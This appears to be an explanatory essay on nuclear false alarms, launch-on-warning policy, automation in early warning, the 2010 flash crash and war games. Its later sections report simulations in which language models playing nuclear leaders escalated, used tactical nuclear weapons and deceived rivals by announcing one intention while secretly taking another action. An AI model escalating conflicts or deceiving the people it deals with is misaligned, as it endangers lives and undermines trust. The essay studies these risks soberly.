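NORAD constantly sent messages to the other posts to check that the lines worked. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In 1980 a faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. On 28 May, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody acted.

A longer failure on 3 June began at about 2:25 a.m. Washington time. The timeline below follows *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), an essay by the nuclear analyst Pavel Podvig. The official accounts it draws on disagree about some details.

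| Minutes after first alarm | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
| 2 | SAC sends bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 4 | With the screen clear, SAC has crews stop engines but stay aboard |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a conference |
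| 24 | The duty officer raises it to a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | An airborne command post takes off in the Pacific |
| 29 | NORAD formally rules out an attack |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

At one point a display showed 220 missiles that had already landed. Hart and Goldwater found that all the posts recognised the data as false within minutes because the sensors showed no launches, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different posts had different numbers. NORAD's staff could not see the error on their own screens because their display received its data by another route. According to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980), Carter's national security adviser, sent to the Pentagon, the president's command aircraft taxied into position for take-off before an officer stopped it.

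NORAD then ran the same equipment again to find the fault. The fault recurred on 6 June, and SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD had added a software check to catch the error, but the check did not stop it, according to the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter. The conference dismissed the alarm after four minutes, but SAC took 17 minutes to end the alert.

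Hart and Goldwater denied that the country had been close to nuclear war, and thought the people in the system had corrected the machine's mistake. They were right about the outcome. No bomber took off, and starting engines is a reversible way to protect aircraft that might otherwise be destroyed on the ground. But Podvig asks why officers who already knew the data was false kept escalating the response. The senators said the threat assessment conference was a way to end the incident and inform everyone. Podvig thinks the officers were following checklists that had no entry for a display they did not trust.

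The best-known story from these years is hard to date. Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when Odom rang to say that other sensors showed nothing. The National Security Archive placed this in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) places it on 3 June 1980. The June alarm fits the hour better, and the false counts that night, 2,020 and 200, add up to nearly 2,200. Odom also described monitoring that night's conference call as "eerie", in a record quoted by the National Security Archive. But Gates blamed exercise tapes, which caused the November alarm. His story is a recollection of what Brzezinski said, and it may combine the two events.

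### What Petrov could decide

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system called Oko signalled that the US had launched a missile from Montana. It then reported four more launches. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at a control centre south of Moscow, had to judge whether the warning was genuine.

Soviet ground radars could give leaders about 15 minutes' warning, and the satellites were supposed to extend that to about 30, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000). Petrov therefore had to judge the alarm before the radars could have detected any warheads. The radar screens were empty, as Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* notes, but they would also have been empty at first in a real attack.

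Petrov expected an American first strike to be massive, so he decided that an alert showing only five missiles was not a real attack. He also knew the software well. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was deputy head of the department that worked on its algorithms, and the military had put Oko into service before it was fully ready. Petrov reported the alert as a false alarm. These accounts contain no evidence that Soviet nuclear forces began preparing to launch.

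The likely cause was sunlight reflecting off high clouds into the satellite's infrared sensors. Forden and colleagues call this explanation a guess, though it is often presented as fact. They based it on the positions of the sun, the satellite and the missile field, and it is a good guess because the three were lined up when the alarm sounded. The next year the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the same fields from an angle at which the same reflection could not appear.

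Petrov's job was to assess the satellite data and report it, and he could not launch anything. At least three higher command levels would have examined the alarm before the political leadership decided how to respond. The computer may also have sent the warning up the chain automatically, since Petrov remembered the General Staff calling for information. A mistaken report from him would have removed one check, but it could not by itself have caused a launch.

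Experts disagree about what the leaders would have done with a mistaken report. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, thought that leaders with only a couple of minutes to decide would have chosen to retaliate. Podvig argues that Soviet forces were organised to retaliate after absorbing a strike, so the General Staff would at most have issued a preliminary command and waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. The popular claim that Petrov saved the world is therefore too strong. Still, Petrov could not know how his superiors would react, and contradicting the computer took courage.

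### Launch on warning

A country that launches on warning fires its missiles when sensors detect an attack, before any warhead lands. The aim is to use land-based missiles before the enemy can destroy them in their silos. The Pentagon calls its version "launch under attack". Blair thought that its adoption in the late 1970s weakened the older safeguard of confirming that an attack was in progress or had already occurred.

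A president who plans to launch on warning must have the warning checked before the missiles land, a deadline that doesn't apply to a president willing to wait for the first explosion. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and radar confirms it after 15, officers might need 5 minutes to assess the data and reach the president, and another 5 to transmit the order and launch. That would leave the president 5 minutes to decide, which is within the three to seven minutes Gates gave. The conference of June 1980 ended after 32 minutes, by which time a real attack would have been over.

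Wright argues that the option to retaliate before an attack is confirmed is not worth the risk. In 2015 the US had about 1,500 warheads on land-based and submarine missiles. If it had lost all 450 land-based missiles, about 1,050 warheads would have remained on submarines, and it is hard to imagine that 1,500 would deter Russia but 1,050 would not. Defenders of the policy reply that a president should have every option, and that taking missiles off alert could start a race to put them back on alert in a crisis. Wright would remove the option from the war plans so that nobody has a reason to race. The argument depends on the submarines staying hidden and able to receive orders, but it shows that delay would do less harm than the deadline suggests. Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) reports that the American and Russian presidents can both still retaliate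 before confirming an attack.

### Why two kinds of sensor help

Dual phenomenology is the rule that two sensors relying on different physical effects must agree before anyone treats a warning as real. An infrared satellite detects the heat of a burning motor, while a radar detects a solid object. Sunlit clouds can therefore set off a false warning from the satellite but not from the radar. In October 1979 an American radar mistook a falling rocket body, whose motor was no longer burning, for a submarine missile. Colonel Odom, who was woken at four in the morning, later wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

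The rule works only if the two sensors do not share a fault, unlike the alarms at Buncefield, which relied on the same gauge. Suppose that satellites and radars each falsely show an attack in one hour out of 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will show a false attack in the same hour about once every 114 years. But if both send their data through a computer that produces false signs of an attack in one hour out of 10,000, officers will see a false attack "confirmed" by both about every 14 months.

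In 1979 and 1980, the false data came from NORAD's computers and communications equipment, while the sensors were working. Officers could tell because some sensor data reached them by a separate route. Even separate sensors can mislead if their errors coincide. Wright points out that the 1979 alarm would have been far more serious if the radars had detected unrelated missile launches at the same time.

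### Perimeter

The Soviet Union developed Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, because it feared an American strike would kill its leaders before they could order retaliation. The National Security Archive describes it as a semi-automatic system that could operate under conditions such as nuclear explosions and loss of contact with the leadership. A few officers in a deep bunker could then launch command rockets, which would transmit launch orders to missiles in their silos.

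The best-supported claim is that Perimeter automated the relay of the order, but people in the bunker still had to fire the command rockets. It is less clear how far machines also judged whether the conditions held, and Russia has not released the records that would settle this. In 2011 Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, said the system was still on duty.

Perimeter could make a hasty launch less likely, because leaders who doubt a warning can wait, knowing that retaliation will follow if they die. Blair was still uneasy about so much automation with so few people in control. If an earthquake or an accident cut communications during a crisis, those few officers would have to interpret the signals alone.

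### Would more automation help?

Software can do some checks faster than people can. In June 1980, a program that blocked missile counts with no matching sensor detection could have stopped the false numbers before the bomber crews ran to their aircraft. NORAD later added a program to check that its outgoing messages matched the data put into them. Better filtering could give leaders more time by removing false alarms and confirming real attacks sooner.

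Hill and Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, go further and argue that people in fast, AI-driven warfare will become bottlenecks and will cope by approving recommendations in bundles or deferring to the machine, so that human control becomes an illusion. Their argument is about high-intensity war in general, in which decisions arrive constantly. It is weaker for a nuclear launch, which is a single decision that leaders can postpone if their forces can survive an attack.

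The rarity of real attacks limits what a filter can achieve. Suppose that a nuclear attack happens once a century and the system falsely shows one every year. Then only one alarm in 101 is real. A filter that removes nine-tenths of the false alarms still leaves ten for each real one. Officers who see an alarm about once a decade, rather than once a year, may also be more inclined to believe it.

A learning system would also have no real nuclear attacks to learn from, so engineers would have to train it partly on simulations. The false alarm that looked most like a real attack, in 1979, was itself a simulation. The errors of 1980 were easy to recognise because a row of random twos made no sense. Podvig asks what would have happened if officers had instead seen an assessment from a sophisticated AI, called NORAD, and found that nobody there knew how the AI had produced it. A fixed rule that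 compares a message with its source is much easier to check in a few minutes. The case for automation is strongest for simple checks like this and weakest for software that assesses whether an attack is under way.

### What governments have promised

In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the US committed to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined it in a similar pledge that year. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A month later, the US annual defence act made it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action. Russia was not part of these pledges.

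None of them is a treaty or allows one country to inspect another's software. The statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision itself, so either country could keep to it while using AI to produce the warning on which its president acts. The American wording of 2022 is stronger because it also covers the actions that inform the decision, but an officer who reads out an AI's assessment might still satisfy it. A stricter rule would require officers to check each warning against sensor data that the same software had not processed. SAC adopted a similar rule after June 1980, instructing its duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's numbers with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews.

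## Machines reacting to machines: the 2010 flash crash and war games

In the false alarms of 1979 to 1983, one side's equipment showed an attack that the other side was not making, and nothing on the other side responded automatically. If both sides relied on automated forces, one machine's mistake could set off a series of automatic responses from both sides before either government understood what was happening. No war is recorded as having started or widened this way. The evidence that it could happen is an analogy with the stock market and some simulations.

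### Four and a half minutes on 6 May 2010

US share prices had been falling all day on 6 May 2010 because of the European debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of an E-mini follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, so selling E-minis is a quick way to protect a portfolio from a falling market. The CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by staff of the agencies that regulate US futures and share trading, reconstructs what happened next.

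The company used a program that was set to sell contracts equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with programs that also took account of price and time, and had needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. This time the whole sale took 20 minutes. According to a New York Times summary quoted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010), the company was Waddell & Reed, and it chose the settings for the program, which Barclays Capital supplied.

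The first buyers were probably high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. Together, these firms rarely hold more than three or four thousand contracts. They had built up about 3,300, and between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 to reduce their risk. In those three minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, many of them bought and quickly resold. Trading volume rose sharply, so the fund's program sold faster.

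The program's rule would have been reasonable if high volume always meant plenty of buyers. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass contracts back and forth until the volume in a minute reaches 50,000, the program sells 4,500, although no new investor has arrived to buy them. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, the fast traders traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. By then the price had fallen more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes.

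At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The exchange had built this safeguard because of stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. The pause begins when such a chain would move the price beyond a set limit, which was six index points for the E-mini. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then sets a new starting price. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise, even though the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51.

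Meanwhile, a second crisis had begun in individual shares. Many firms' programs had automatically stopped trading because prices were moving sharply, and staff had to work out whether the data was wrong or something terrible had happened. Some firms left the market altogether. With few real buyers remaining, sell orders reached placeholder quotes, which firms post far from the market price only because they have to quote something. Some trades went through at a penny and others at $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00 p.m. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 p.m. level.

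The exchange's pause and the firms' own pauses seem to have had opposite effects. The exchange stopped all trading in E-minis, which gave buyers time to return, whereas firms that stopped separately took buyers out of a market that was still running.

### The dispute over the cause

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, replied that the fund had made less than 5 per cent of all sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and had sold more than half its contracts while the price was rising. Neither figure contradicts the official account. The fund's share of sales looks small partly because the total includes contracts that fast traders were passing among themselves. Between 2:32 and 2:45, some longer-term investors sold over 80,000 contracts net, and others bought about 50,000. The fund's program sold about 35,000 of the 80,000. Without those sales, and with everything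 else unchanged, the longer-term buyers could have absorbed the rest.

CME Group (2015) still maintained that the futures market had not caused the crash and said that regulators agreed, although the official report traces the trouble to that market.

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, compared E-mini trading on 6 May with trading on the previous three days. It found that fast traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. Short-term intermediaries as a group never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. A 2014 version of the study concluded that the fast traders had not caused the crash but had contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants. This is the most useful finding for the comparison with war because it suggests that programs can become dangerous in combination while each behaves as usual.

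US authorities later blamed Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, for part of the crash. Sarao used spoofing, which means misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) reports that Sarao admitted running a spoofing program for over four hours that day. Its orders made up 20 to 29 per cent of all sell orders waiting in the market. Sarao cancelled them at 2:40 p.m. New York time, about a minute before the steepest fall began.

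Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in a study also called *The Flash Crash*, thought it highly unlikely that Sarao had caused the crash, because orders so far from the current price had little or no effect on later prices. Sarao later admitted to contributing to an imbalance of orders, but this does not refute them, because contributing to an imbalance is a weaker claim than causing the crash.

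Aldrich and colleagues also question whether the five-second pause ended the fall. Reports of trades in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 had been reaching the market later and later. Shortly after the pause, the delay reached 90 seconds and the reports began to carry a label marking them as late. Traders may have returned because they could again tell old prices from new ones, or the pause may have made the correction possible. The labels appeared so soon after the pause that their effects are hard to separate.

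Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* offers a third view that does not depend on finding a culprit. It compares modern markets to a nuclear power plant because both are complex and tightly coupled. If that is right, another trigger might have caused a crash later even without the fund or Sarao.

### One exchange, one regulator, reversible trades

Finance had three advantages in stopping the crash and repairing the damage. First, the E-mini traded on a single exchange, so one computer could halt it for all traders. Second, although shares traded in many places, a single regulator could set rules for all of them. In June 2010 the SEC approved a rule that stops trading in a share across the US for five minutes if its price moves 10 per cent within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Third, the exchanges could cancel the worst trades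 afterwards, while a missile strike can't be undone.

A pause has to be long enough for people to understand what is happening. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well on 6 May but might be too short after important news.

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, has warned for years of a "flash war". In Foreign Policy (2018), he pointed out that battlefields lack the market's automatic halts. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he explains why armies might automate anyway. If one side automates to react faster, the other has to do the same to keep up, and both may end up less safe. The fighting could then become too fast for leaders to control, making it hard to limit or end. No authority above states can force armies to halt the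 way a regulator can force traders to.

Scharre is more cautious than the phrase "flash war" suggests. In the 2021 essay, Scharre denied that there was an AI arms race in the usual sense, since AI research made up only about 0.7 per cent of the Pentagon's budget in 2020. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre expected machine control to spread from missile defence to whole fronts over several decades.

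### Can one side stop the spiral?

A simple model shows why speed matters so much, and what one side could do about it. Suppose that two automated forces each answer an attack with one that is 10 per cent larger. After 20 replies, the attacks are

1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7

times as large as the first. If each reply takes a day, the governments have almost three weeks to stop the spiral, but if each takes a second, they have 20 seconds.

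If one side limits its replies to 80 per cent of the attack it has just suffered, while the other still adds 10 per cent, each pair of replies multiplies the attacks by 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88. After 20 replies, the attacks have shrunk to 28 per cent of their original size. In general, if one side multiplies each attack by a and the other by b, the exchange dies down when a·b is less than 1, so one side can stop this kind of spiral by itself, without a regulator or an agreement.

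The best reply to Scharre's argument is that commanders can limit their own weapons without the enemy's permission. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law wants armed forces to borrow circuit breakers from finance to keep AI systems from escalating a conflict by accident. Scharre also describes commanders who act like coaches on a sideline, changing the general instructions while machines do the fighting. The US imposed such a limit in 2003, when it withdrew the Patriot batteries' authority to fire without permission.

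That limit did little harm because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at the batteries. In the model, too, the enemy only reacts. An enemy that wants a war will keep attacking, and if it knows when the other side's weapons pause, it can attack during the pause. Scharre also points out that a human soldier can follow a vague instruction such as "defend yourself, but don't start a war". Software may need a precise threshold instead, and nobody can foresee every situation in which that threshold will be wrong.

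The sensible limit on automatic responses therefore depends on the weapon. An interceptor that hits only incoming missiles does the enemy little direct harm, so it can usually fire automatically without causing escalation, as long as it identifies its targets correctly. A strike on enemy territory invites retaliation and should require a person's approval. Automatic responses can also be reversible, as starting the bombers' engines was in June 1980.

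States could agree on some limits in advance. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Scharre proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems. They modeled it on a 1972 agreement that set rules for how US and Soviet ships and aircraft should behave near each other. Such rules would help most in a crisis that both sides want to survive, and much less once a war had started, when each side would have reasons to hide how its weapons behave.

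### People, then language models, at war

In 2020 Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, which describes the simulation closest to Scharre's worry. The war game used no AI and was set in a future Asia where both sides have many autonomous weapons. People played the governments and decided how much autonomy to give their forces. They changed those settings to signal resolve, and the machines' speed led to escalation that nobody had intended.

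The RAND game exposed a problem that the stock market doesn't have. A government may switch its weapons to automatic as a threat, to show that it won't back down, and so lose some of its ability to back down. But the people running the game had to imagine how the machines would behave, so the game shows that experts find such an escalation plausible, not how likely it is.

Human players can also escalate because they expect too much of a new weapon. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a war-gaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, ran games in which players on the brink of nuclear war received a cyber weapon that could attack the enemy's nuclear command system, along with a warning that its effects were uncertain. Schneider reports in *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea* that many players ignored the uncertainty because they wanted a way out, and that those who knew least about nuclear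 strategy were more likely to use the weapon and to attack the enemy's nuclear forces. Such overconfidence could start a war even if every machine worked slowly and waited for approval.

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, including Schneider, published war game simulations with language models as the players. In each simulation, a single model controlled eight imaginary nations for 14 turns. Each nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. All five models tested showed some escalation, even in a scenario that began without a conflict. The nations often built up their arms, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons. The most erratic model was a version of GPT-4 without the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot. These models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of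 historical interest.

The same year, Max Lamparth, Schneider and colleagues compared language models with human players. More than 100 national security experts played a fictional crisis between the US and China in teams, and the models simulated teams facing the same choices. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts', but they could be more aggressive, and they varied with the model and the instructions. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, so a planner who used these models to predict a particular opponent's behavior could have been badly misled.

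### Twenty-one nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the most detailed test of newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played once against a copy of itself. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They chose from 30 described options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only the side whose choice was replaced knew.

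Each model played 14 sides, including both sides of the game against its own copy. The table shows the number of sides on which each model reached a given level, converted from Payne's percentages.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear alerts or threats | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | 9 | 4 | 5 |
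| All-out nuclear war | 0 | 1 | 2 |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because of a simulated accident. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a larger nuclear campaign in the other. Gemini chose its all-out war deliberately. No model used any of the eight options for making a concession, and threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance.

GPT-5.2 played very differently under deadlines. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of the six sides it played without a deadline and in all eight it played with one. If deadlines made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large only about three times in 1,000. The calculation treats the sides as independent, which is not quite true, and the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, as Payne acknowledges. But the result fits an old concern that leaders in a nuclear crisis who expect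 to lose by a fixed time may take risks they would otherwise refuse.

The rules probably explain some of the escalation. Every game produced a winner, so a model that made concessions to keep the peace would usually have lost. A version that rewarded both sides for avoiding war might have produced very different play. The games also had no human players, so it is hard to know whether people would have been more careful under the same rules.

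The models used deception when the rules made it available and useful. Payne's claim that they attempted it spontaneously goes a little too far, because the game had them make a public announcement, take a separate private action, and assess credibility. The reasons the models wrote down are not direct evidence of why they acted, because a model can produce a convincing explanation that does not match the calculation behind its choice.

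Other researchers can test these doubts because Payne published the code and results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers a wider range of decisions, including proliferation and arms control as well as escalation. Tests like these would be more informative if they changed one rule at a time, for example by adding a deadline to a scenario that had none.

The flash crash is still better evidence than the language-model games of how two narrow systems might interact in a fast loop, because real programs reacted to one another with real money at stake. The games do not show how the narrow systems now in service would interact. Patriot's software classifies tracks without weighing a rival leader's reputation, and summarising documents for an army does not require a language model to choose between surrender and nuclear war. The games are more relevant to a possible future use,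 in which staff ask a model what to do in a crisis and it recommends escalation more readily under a deadline.

### Could machines calm a crisis?

Better information or more time might also prevent a war. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that there is a legitimate case for using AI in nuclear warning, where it could help detect what an adversary is doing and give leaders more time to decide. Schneider also thinks AI could improve early warning, and that it may reduce the influence of fear, anger and fatigue on soldiers. Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler argued in 2024 that AI might help leaders correct misperceptions and understand an opponent's fears.

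The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 illustrates the value of having time to think. President Kennedy's advisers held 43 hours of recorded meetings, which gave them a chance to reconsider their first ideas.

The benefit depends on how governments use the time that software saves. Before the Minab strike, faster software helped staff prepare more targets, but checking did not keep up. If both sides use the saved time to attack sooner, each has less warning than before and no more time to think. A system that detects an opponent's preparations may also make a defensive move look like the start of an attack.

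As with nuclear warnings, the case for using software is strongest when it checks facts, such as whether an opponent's forces have returned to base. The case is weaker when the software recommends a response, since the models in these games often recommended force. It is weakest when the software also carries out the response, because faster analysis then gives no one extra time.

None of these simulations measured whether AI support helps human leaders make better decisions. Researchers could test this by giving some expert teams an AI adviser and others only human staff, then running both through the same simulated crises. These would need to include both false warnings and real attacks, because a system that always advised waiting would look wise if every warning were false, even though its advice could be disastrous in a real attack.
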